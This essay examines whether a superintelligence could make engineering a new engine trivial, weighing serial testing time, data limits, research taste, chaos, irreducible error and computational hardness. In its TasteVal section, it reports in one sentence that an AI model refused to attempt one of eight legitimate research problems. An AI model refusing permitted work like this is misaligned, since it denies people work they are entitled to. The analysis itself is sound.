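The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show that adding processors speeds up a program less than people might hope. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes on thinking, and let *s* be how many times faster the thinking becomes. Then

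speed-up of the whole programme = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is one half, extra thinking speed can never make the programme more than twice as fast.

| Change | Thinking (months) | Serial time (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 48 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 2.4 | 24 | 26.4 | 1.8 |
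| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0.02 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Unlimited thinking speed | 0 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Unlimited thinking speed and half the testing | 0 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

In the last row, better judgement halves the serial time, which is all testing in this example. A good engineer can decide that a prototype isn't worth building, or see after two weeks that a three-month test has already answered the question. Faster thinking can't shorten the serial time, so in Bostrom's terms, a speed superintelligence with ordinary judgement would need 24 months, while a quality superintelligence might need far fewer.

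The result depends heavily on how much of the programme is assumed to be thinking. If thinking took up 90% of it, unlimited thinking speed would cut the programme to just under five months. If thinking took up 20%, the programme would still take more than 38 months. Engineers also do some of their thinking while tests are running, and speeding that up would save no time.

To finish in a day, a superintelligence would have to cut the 24 months of serial time by a factor of about 730. Building and testing the engine would therefore be trivial only if most of the experiments were unnecessary, however fast the system could think.

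### How much a superintelligence could learn from little data

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that building and testing could be trivial. In the story, the average IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a code at one bit per second. After about six weeks, people have about four million bits, which most scientists come to treat as a picture of objects in another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then, physicists have worked out much of how that universe behaves.

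Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame and take it seriously, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

As Yudkowsky explains, one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by likelihood. Picking one design out of a million equally likely candidates therefore takes at least 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A durability test that shows only whether an engine survived provides at most one bit. The same test provides millions of bits if hundreds of sensors record temperatures, pressures and vibrations throughout. A superintelligence might learn as much from one such test as human engineers learn from dozens.

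But the data have to be relevant. Yudkowsky himself notes that an observer can't learn about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it. No amount of thought about a falling apple would show how a new alloy cracks. His story also shows the value of new data. After the first picture, brilliant people spent ten years unable to settle which of two main theories was right. The first 128 bits of the second picture settled it. After the third picture, they had to make a major change to the surviving theory. Because the story is fiction, Yudkowsky could decide how much each picture revealed.

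In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal called the passage about the apple wrong, or at least misleading. One problem is that Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity predict almost exactly the same fall. The difference would be far smaller than a pixel, so the video would give no reason to prefer general relativity, the more complicated theory. Thinking of general relativity would still be impressive, but in engineering someone also has to find out which hypothesis is true before the company orders the tooling.

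*Contra EY* argues that an AI would need trial and error just as human inventors do. By its count, 27 years passed between the start of the Wright brothers' work and the first mass-produced aeroplane, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. It grants that people can build things much faster when they draw on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Charles Lindbergh's transatlantic plane, the *Spirit of St. Louis*, took 60 days. The essay predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

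An engine slightly better than today's would be old technology, like the fighter, while one with a completely new way of burning fuel would be closer to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was new technology.

The 30-year figure is much less convincing. A commenter pointed out that some of the essay's cases took so long because few people were working on them, or because suitable materials didn't exist yet. The essay also counts 63 years from the first working submarine to the first one that sank a warship, but hardly anyone was trying for much of that time. Another commenter agreed that an AI would need plenty of trial and error but doubted that it would have to be as slow as people.

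One of the replies suggests a way to need fewer experiments. An AI designing proteins could avoid shapes whose behaviour it could not predict, and build something more complicated out of simple, predictable pieces. An engine designer could likewise use only familiar alloys at familiar temperatures. Tests would then mostly confirm what the designer expected, but this caution would rule out some of the best engines.

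### What limits the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei described how powerful AI could improve the world. He imagined millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected both the idea that it would solve every engineering problem within days and the idea that it would add very little.

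Amodei borrowed a way of thinking from economics. If an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Similarly, extra intelligence is worth little when something else is in short supply. He listed five things that could limit it, and each applies to engines:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Metal takes time to cool, and an engine test takes as long as it takes. Experiments often have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
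- **The need for data.** Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Designers of an engine that burns fuel in a new way would be in a similar position.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** An engine that breaks emissions law is not a success, and an AI that respects the law has to wait for certification.
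- **Physical laws.** The limits on thermal efficiency are an example.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen. An AI could develop a faster way to measure wear, build a better test stand or help to improve the certification process. The limits would slow it badly at first, but it would find more and more ways around them, although it could not change the laws of physics. On this view, a superintelligence might take years to produce its first engine but only weeks to produce its twentieth.

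He also suggests that a discovery people could have made much earlier is one sign that a field is held back mainly by a lack of intelligence. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. The evidence from engine design is mixed. Engineers were slow to exploit the 1880s idea behind the demonstration truck engine, but they had known about it all along, so a lack of cleverness can't be the whole explanation.

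Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) puts more weight than Amodei does on human failings and on legal and institutional constraints. For a car engine, this seems right about the last few months of a programme and less right about the earlier months, because a company can build and test prototypes without permission but cannot sell the engine until the regulator approves it.

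### Whether better judgement can replace experiments

Researchers use the phrase "research taste" for skill in choosing problems and experiments and in interpreting the results. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* presents the argument that a researcher with enough taste would need no new experiments, because the old ones would already contain everything needed for the next design. That could be true of a small change to a familiar engine, but not of an engine that runs under conditions nobody has measured.

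In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI can design and interpret experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. A separate AI model did all the programming, so attempts differed only in the choice and interpretation of experiments. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip for training AI, for up to 40 hours in total. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and kept the best attempt at each.

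Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts. If the best human needed 23 hours of experiments to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 10. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also refused to attempt one of the eight problems. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

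Each attempt could run only one experiment at a time, so the result is about serial time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer series of experiments is not interchangeable with more experiments at once, because it gives a researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. If the same factor of 2.3 applied to the engine example, its 24 months of serial time would shrink to a little over 10, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 21 months.

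Extra thinking may have replaced some of the experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient, although with so few problems this could be chance. It also began writing down numerical predictions before each experiment and deciding in advance what would make it stop early. Engineers could do both on a test stand.

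There are good reasons not to expect the same factor for engines. Scoring a solution in *TasteVal* usually took less than ten minutes, whereas a durability test can take months. The problems also came with a reliable measure of progress. When *TasteVal* withheld this measure on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though the drop could be due to chance. An engineer who wants an engine to last 15 years has no such measure to check each day.

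The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated anything. An engine team looking for a gain of half a percentage point in efficiency would have to repeat its tests to tell the gain from noise.

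Finally, none of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human ones. The experiment therefore tested skill at adapting known methods, which is closer to refining an existing engine than to inventing a new kind.

### Ways to shorten the serial part

Better tools have already shortened engine programmes by removing much of the waiting that once looked unavoidable. Assembly Magazine's *AIA* (2003) reports that the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney halved its development time with new software and had test parts ready in 7 months instead of 15. These figures may have come from the software's supplier, which the article names, but a saving of that size is plausible.

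Parallel tests could save even more time. Suppose each candidate engine has a 30% chance of passing a three-month durability test. A company testing one engine at a time would need about ten months on average to find one that passed. If it tested ten at once, it would have a 97% chance of finding one in the first three months. This assumes that the engines fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten used the same faulty bearing, they would probably all fail, and the company would need another round. Each round would still take three months, however many engines the company tested at once.

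Once robots can reliably handle unfamiliar parts, they could build prototypes and change the tooling day and night. On Noahpinion, Smith points out that a company can invest in more robots and data centres, whereas nobody knows how to increase the number of human workers quickly. More robots would shorten any queue for a machine or a skilled worker, but castings would still take as long to cool.

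Smith also thinks AI could capture tacit knowledge. Workers could wear smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, while sensors track the machines around them. An AI could combine the recordings from hundreds of people and suggest small changes to the process. Smith expects that many of the changes would fail, but that the successful ones would spread quickly and lead to further improvements. He thinks this requires only the ability to process huge amounts of data very fast, not superhuman intelligence. It does require the workers' cooperation, and the recordings would miss anything a worker notices by smell or touch unless a sensor also detected it.

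A superintelligence might be sure enough of a design to skip the durability test, but the test also helps convince regulators and car buyers, who could not easily tell a justified prediction from an overconfident one. They might trust the superintelligence and accept shorter tests after its first few engines had lasted as long as it predicted. Building that record would take years, because the engines would have to age first.

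## Whether greater intelligence keeps making tasks easier

Premise 4 assumes that more intelligence keeps making engineering easier until it becomes trivial. The rival hypothesis, diminishing returns to intelligence, is that each gain in intelligence improves results by less than the one before. If this is right, a superintelligence could be far more intelligent than people and still build an engine only a little better than theirs.

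Greater intelligence could stop improving results for three reasons. People might already be close to the upper limit of intelligence. The available data might not determine the answer, however well anyone reasons about them. Or the answer might take too much computing to find.

Calling a task trivial is a claim about the effort it takes, so a levelling-off in results does not by itself show that the task is hard. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could at best draw against that child. But the child has to concentrate, while a cheap chip can find each perfect move in a tiny fraction of a second. Extra ability removes nearly all the effort here, even though it cannot improve the result. Similarly, if the best possible engine were only slightly better than today's, a superintelligence might still find it very easily.

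### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, argued that intelligence has a ceiling in a series of March 2026 posts, which Smith quotes on Noahpinion. Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and objected to treating it as a quantity like height that can keep rising, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and more polishing hardly matters once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. Chollet thinks individual people have not quite reached the bound. He accepts that machines will also have more speed and memory, but says people can get most of those advantages from tools. He has held a similar view since at least 2017, when MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* answered an essay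 of his.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell explains that the ratio measures how efficiently someone turns experience into general models of the world. Someone who learns a rule from three examples has a higher ratio than someone who needs three thousand.

The thermal efficiency of an engine is also a conversion ratio with an upper limit, so how much it can improve depends on where it starts. The same is true of minds. If people learn 80% of what a perfect learner could from the same data, a superintelligence could learn at most 1.25 times as much as they do, but if people learn 1%, it could learn up to 100 times as much. Chollet's argument depends on the true figure being high, and nobody has measured it. Towell names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical optimum. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer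 can carry it out in full, so nobody can compare a person with it directly.

Smith had suggested something similar in an earlier post. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. It may not be possible to choose lunch much better than such a person does. This is plausible mostly because the best lunch is only slightly better than the second best. Engine designs differ much more in quality, and most possible designs would not run at all.

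In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The psychologist Gary Klein reported that when experts imagine how a situation will develop, they usually track about three causes and six steps. He suspected that working memory was the reason. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables.

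Chollet would answer that engineers have computers and notebooks. Towell replies, much as Deutsch's critics did, that a notebook does not help anyone think about hundreds of variables at once. His example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades without solving it. Chollet could fairly say that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built. But if people can keep up with an AI only by using another AI, the tool is doing what human thinking could not. AlphaFold also learned from a large collection of protein shapes that people had measured in laboratories, so it needed data as well as better thinking.

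Matrix multiplication is a rare case where we can measure how far experts were from a real limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the ordinary way of multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Researchers have tried for decades to lower that exponent. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, lists the results. The exponent fell from 3 to about 2.807 in 1969 and to 2.376 by 1990. Between then and August 2026 it fell by only 0.005, which looked very much like diminishing returns near a limit.

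In October OpenAI's AI lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25, a drop about 25 times as large as that of the previous 36 years combined. The following month OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the limit. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), any procedure built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Experts' progress had almost stopped even though they were not close to this limit. Slow human progress on engines is therefore weak evidence that engines are nearly as good as they can be.

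This example is one of the AI's successes, so there may usually be less room for improvement than it suggests. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. The new multiplication methods also have little practical use, because the exponent describes what happens as the grids become extremely large.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

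An AI might also use its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the benefit of doing so the return on cognitive reinvestment. He compares this return to *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to. In the first reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

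If each improvement to an AI made possible another one half as large, the total would never be more than twice the first improvement, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Yudkowsky uses *k* for the size of each improvement relative to the one before, so *k* is ½ in this example. He calls a *k* below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, which he calls "combustion". If *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, the result is the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described.

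The argument that the gains from greater intelligence would taper off is that most searches need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement. Suppose a designer produces engine variants at random, and their efficiencies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of 10 variants would typically beat the average by about 0.8 points, the best of 1,000 by 1.6 and the best of a million by 2.4. Going from 1,000 variants to a million takes a thousand times as much computing and adds only 0.8 points.

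But an intelligent designer doesn't choose variants at random. With the same number of simulations for the stent, Astra reduced the strain about three times as much as the optimisation program Tosca. Better judgement about where to search can still bring good returns when extra searching brings very little.

Yudkowsky bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. Sotala also cites Yudkowsky's point that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

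Yudkowsky admits that his comparison of the two periods is "incredibly oversimplified". It is reasonable evidence that returns had not collapsed by the time evolution produced humans, but it can't show what happens at higher levels of intelligence, because the fossils would look the same if there were a ceiling slightly above the human level. Culture also accounts for much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, and brain size does not measure it.

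### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows until the outcome is very different. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.01°C, and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days it has doubled ten times and is about 10°C, so the forecast is useless. With instruments a thousand times as accurate, the forecast would start with an error of 0.00001°C and reach the same error after 40 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more days.

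The figures are invented, but Sotala describes the same pattern in real forecasting, where looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. No amount of intelligence would remove the problem, because two atmospheres that produce identical readings on every instrument can later have different weather. A superintelligence could build more instruments and use their readings better to extend useful forecasts by some days, but each extra day would take more effort than the one before.

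Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. For example, nobody can predict exactly which firing of a car engine's cylinder will knock, so many engines already have a sensor that detects knock and a computer that adjusts the spark timing.

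### Forecasts and irreducible error

Irreducible error is the error that no predictor can remove, because the outcome is partly random or the data do not determine it. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think this error is high in many areas that matter and that people are already close to the limit it sets on accuracy. They see chess as an exception, where human weaknesses left a lot of room for a machine to do better. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections.

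An election forecast shows how little room for improvement there might be. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question adds up the squared errors on both outcomes. Complete certainty in the right answer scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.5. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. The best possible forecast is then 70%, which scores 0.42 on average. A forecast of 60% scores 0.44, which is only 0.02 worse, and it would take more than 300 elections like this one to be reasonably sure that the difference was not luck.

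The best evidence on how well people can forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and described by Sotala. At the end of the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, had an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants (lower is better). After the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07, the score of someone who always gives about an 81% chance to the outcome that occurs. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

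These results count against the idea that ordinary experts are near the limit. Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material, though the agencies have never confirmed this figure. The results count less against Narayanan and Kapoor, because their prediction compares AI with trained people, and a score of 0.07 leaves little room for improvement on questions like those. Some of the change between the two years may have come from easier questions. For events three to five years away, human accuracy falls towards chance, and it is unclear how much of that decline is unavoidable.

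AI's recent progress in forecasting does not settle the question either. Smith wrote in his earlier post that AI had become much better at forecasting over the previous year. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they expect AI to catch up with trained people and then stop improving. To refute them, an AI would have to clearly beat the best human teams over several hundred events. Matching those teams would be consistent with both their view and the view that AI can improve further.

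Smith replies that the world may contain regularities that are too complicated for people to grasp or explain but that AI can still use. He calls them "cloud laws". His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind the way people communicate and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, even though nobody could state the rules. Smith suggests that economics, plasma and turbulent air might have similar regularities. If he is right, AI could reduce some of the error that looks irreducible to people.

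Language is a good example, but an unusually favourable one, because people had written an enormous amount of text for the models to learn from. Engineers can produce more examples of turbulence by running detailed simulations, but they have far fewer records of how a new alloy cracks. Cloud laws would therefore help most with how the fuel burns and least with how long the engine lasts, at least until someone had tested many engines.

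### Problems that take too much computing

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but may take far too long to find. The standard example is satisfiability, which 许 (2026) explains as a puzzle about switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. The goal is to set the switches so that they satisfy every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings. Each extra switch doubles that number, so a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can take this form.

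Faster computers do not help much with a search like this. A computer a billion times as fast could search the settings of only about 30 more switches in the same time, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on the blog of the venture firm Pebblebed, Adams (2026) uses such problems to argue that superintelligence would be less powerful than people fear. He says intelligence has no technical definition, while hardness has a precise one that applies to every possible method, however clever its inventor. He concludes that hard problems would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people.

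Gwern lists the premises that this kind of argument depends on. Most tasks that matter must be hard in the technical sense, so that any agent can solve only small cases. The best agent must be able to solve cases only slightly larger than others can, and must gain only slightly more by doing so. Gwern thinks each of these premises is doubtful or false.

The main weakness is that the theorems are usually about finding the exact best answer in every possible case, including the worst, but people rarely need that. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes. Yet Gwern reports that researchers have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest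 possible length.

Worst-case guarantees look much less impressive. If a detour through a third city never shortens the trip between two others, a fast method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. Computational Complexity reports that researchers finally lowered the 1.5 in 2020, by one part in 10³⁶. Practical programs get within a tiny fraction of a percent of the best route on very large maps, so the guarantee alone understates progress on route planning.

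These successes count against Adams's argument, but they also support diminishing returns. If an ordinary program has already found a route within 0.0474% of the best one, a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could shorten it by at most that much. Where good approximations exist, computational hardness is little obstacle, and a more intelligent agent has little left to gain.

Breaking a code is different, because an almost correct key is useless. The problem may be too hard for an agent of any intelligence to solve directly. Gwern points out that spies seldom try to break codes directly. The US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post, stolen keys and placed hidden weaknesses in software. Engineers can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

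Gwern also quotes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam about AI designing better AI. It assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that difficulty grows with the square is a guess. As Gwern notes, the calculation also assumes that the AI has no more computers or time than the team had, whereas a successful AI could probably get more of both.

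### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main assumptions behind the theory of hard problems. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that the time needed to solve the switch puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Aaronson (2026) reports that the AI's method takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n switches. Because √log n keeps growing, this time eventually falls below every true exponential.

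Researchers had used the hypothesis and a stronger version of it to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than they are now. Those arguments now rest on a false assumption. Their conclusion may still be true, but someone would have to show it another way.

The new method has almost no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every setting unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store a puzzle that large. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new method will never beat CDCL, the method that practical solvers use, which learns a new rule from each dead end.

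The larger question of P versus NP is still open. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check in such a time. If the two classes are the same, the switch puzzle and tens of thousands of equivalent problems can all be solved this fast. Adams's argument depends on the two being different, which nearly all experts believe, so the October result does not refute him. But many experts had also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so their belief that P and NP differ is now slightly weaker evidence that they do.

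AI has also proved some limits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof, in November, of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that computing a formula called the permanent of a matrix, using only additions and multiplications, takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Such a result would limit a superintelligence as much as it limits people.

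Neither answer to P versus NP would necessarily change much for engineers. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that P and NP could be equal, but the method for solving NP problems could be too slow to use. They could also be different while existing programs work well on the problems people care about.

### Which limit applies to an engine

Tasks differ a great deal in what stops a more intelligent agent from doing better.

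| Task | Main limit | What more intelligence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Playing noughts and crosses | People can already play perfectly | Only speed |
| Planning a long delivery route | Computing, for the exact best answer | Usually a fraction of a percent |
| Reading an encrypted message without the key | Computing, and a near miss is useless | Little, unless there is a way around the code |
| Forecasting the weather a month ahead | Chaos | Some extra days of useful forecasts |
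| Forecasting a close election | Irreducible error | Probably a small gain |
| Proving an open conjecture | Mainly the ability of mathematicians | A great deal |
| Getting people to take their medicine | Other people's habits | Uncertain |

The last row comes from *The hard problems for superintelligence*, which lists problems that intelligence may barely affect: changing habits and values, coordinating rival groups and persuading people to give up privileges. It adds that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might solve some of them, though in ways that could be very unsafe.

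Engine-making spans more than one row. Choosing the shape of each part is most like planning the delivery route. Finding the exact best combination of thousands of dimensions may be impossible, but a buyer would never notice if a design fell short of the best by a tenth of a percent. The difficulty of finding the exact best design should therefore not stop a superintelligence from designing a better engine. The thermodynamic ceiling limits how good the engine can be, but it does not limit how easily a superintelligence could get close to that ceiling.

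Burning fuel is turbulent, and no two firings of a cylinder are quite the same, but a designer only needs to predict the average. At 2,400 revolutions a minute, each cylinder of an ordinary four-stroke engine fires 72,000 times an hour. If the work from each firing varied randomly by 5%, the hourly average would vary by only about 0.02%. Election forecasters can't average out randomness this way because each election happens only once.

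Rare failures are harder to predict than averages. One engine in a thousand might break early because of a tiny flaw in the metal, and even a perfect model could not predict which one without a way of finding the flaw. A superintelligence could estimate the share that would fail, inspect parts more carefully, or make them thicker. Thicker parts would add weight, so guarding against unpredictable failures this way would make the engine slightly worse even if designing it were easy.

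For an unfamiliar kind of engine, missing data remain the most serious limit. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin as saying that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts", so somebody still has to run the experiments, which takes time because they have to be done one after another.

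## How large the gap would have to be

Premise 4 requires a capability gap large enough to make engineering trivial, but it does not specify how large that is. Calling the system "ten times smarter than a person" would not settle this, because the phrase has no agreed meaning.

IQ cannot measure how large the gap would have to be. An IQ score is a person's rank among others of the same age, written as a number. The average is 100, and about one person in 30,000 reaches 160. No score stands for zero intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not 1.5 times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. An IQ of 1,000 would be meaningless, because on the bell curve that defines the scale, fewer than one person in a quadrillion would reach even 220, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived.

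### Measures that have a meaning

The gap between two agents has a definite size only if they do the same task and someone measures a specific quantity, such as time or money.

Speed is the simplest measure of the gap. It compares how long two agents take to reach results of the same quality. In 2020 the developers of the chess program Stockfish estimated that, on a four-core processor, it could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for the whole game. The estimate did not come from a match, but someone could test the claim that Stockfish is 1,000 times as fast at champion-level chess.

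Running more copies of an AI lets more work go on at once, but it does not make any copy better at its job. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the world's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, more investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Ten more years at that rate would multiply the total by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, more copies could run than there are people. However, Second Thoughts expects that a million Einsteins on a single project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments.

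The gap in cost is the difference in how much money it would take to get the same result. From the same trends, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more capable models may need more computing, which would offset some of the saving. A fair comparison with a human team must also include the pay of anyone who supervises the AI or checks its work.

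The last measure, success rate at a given difficulty, is closest to what people usually mean by "smarter". It needs a scale that compares ability with difficulty, and chess players have used one for decades.

### From a lead to a success rate

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each chess player a rating. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the first player's expected score per game is

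expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, from 10 to 1 at 400 points to 100 to 1 at 800. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change any expected score. For the same reason, a rating of 2800 does not mean a player is twice as good as one rated 1400.

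Psychologists who design tests use nearly the same formula. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A question's difficulty is the level of ability at which people get it right half the time. The curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer is the same as the Elo curve, except that one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. The Elo formula therefore also works when the opponent is a task, with D as the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty.

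The same gap can look very different on different tasks. A system that is 400 points better than a human engineer succeeds 91% of the time on a task the engineer gets right half the time, which looks like a huge advantage. On a task the engineer gets right 99% of the time, the system succeeds 99.9% of the time, and hardly anybody would notice the difference. On a task the engineer gets right 1% of the time, the system still fails about nine times in ten.

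### A task of 1,000 steps

An engine project requires many steps, and a small chance of error in each adds up. If a task has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing it is the chance of success at one step raised to the power of 1,000.

| Lead over the difficulty of each step | Success at one step | Success at all 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 91% | Practically zero |
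| 800 points | 99% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,200 points | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1,600 points | 99.99% | 90% |
| 2,000 points | 99.999% | 99% |

Without any checks, an agent that gets 99 steps out of 100 right would almost never finish the whole task. Between 800 and 1,600 points, the chance of finishing it rises from very low to fairly high. A system could therefore improve steadily for years while failing at long projects, then start completing most of them after a fairly small further gain.

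A more intelligent agent may also find a plan with fewer steps. Second Thoughts illustrates this with a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. You can find how far the fly travels by adding up an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips, but it is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. If each step has a 99.9% chance of success, cutting a plan from 1,000 steps to 500 raises its chance of success from 37% to 61%.

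Delays compound in a similar way. Second Thoughts gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each step. The project takes four times as long, and large projects have many more layers of planning where this can happen.

### How checking replaces ability

Few engineers would do 1,000 steps without checking any of them. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a check catches 99% of its errors so that it can redo those steps. Only about one step in 10,000 then stays wrong, which gives the agent a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-step task without an error. It would have to redo only about ten steps. Without the check, it would need 800 more points of ability for the same result.

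A reliable way to recognise correct answers also makes repeated attempts useful. An agent that is 400 points short of a task's difficulty succeeds only 9% of the time. With such a check and 25 independent attempts, its chance rises to 91%, the same as a single attempt by an agent 800 points better. Many copies of a mediocre system can therefore sometimes replace one brilliant system, but not if they all make the same mistake.

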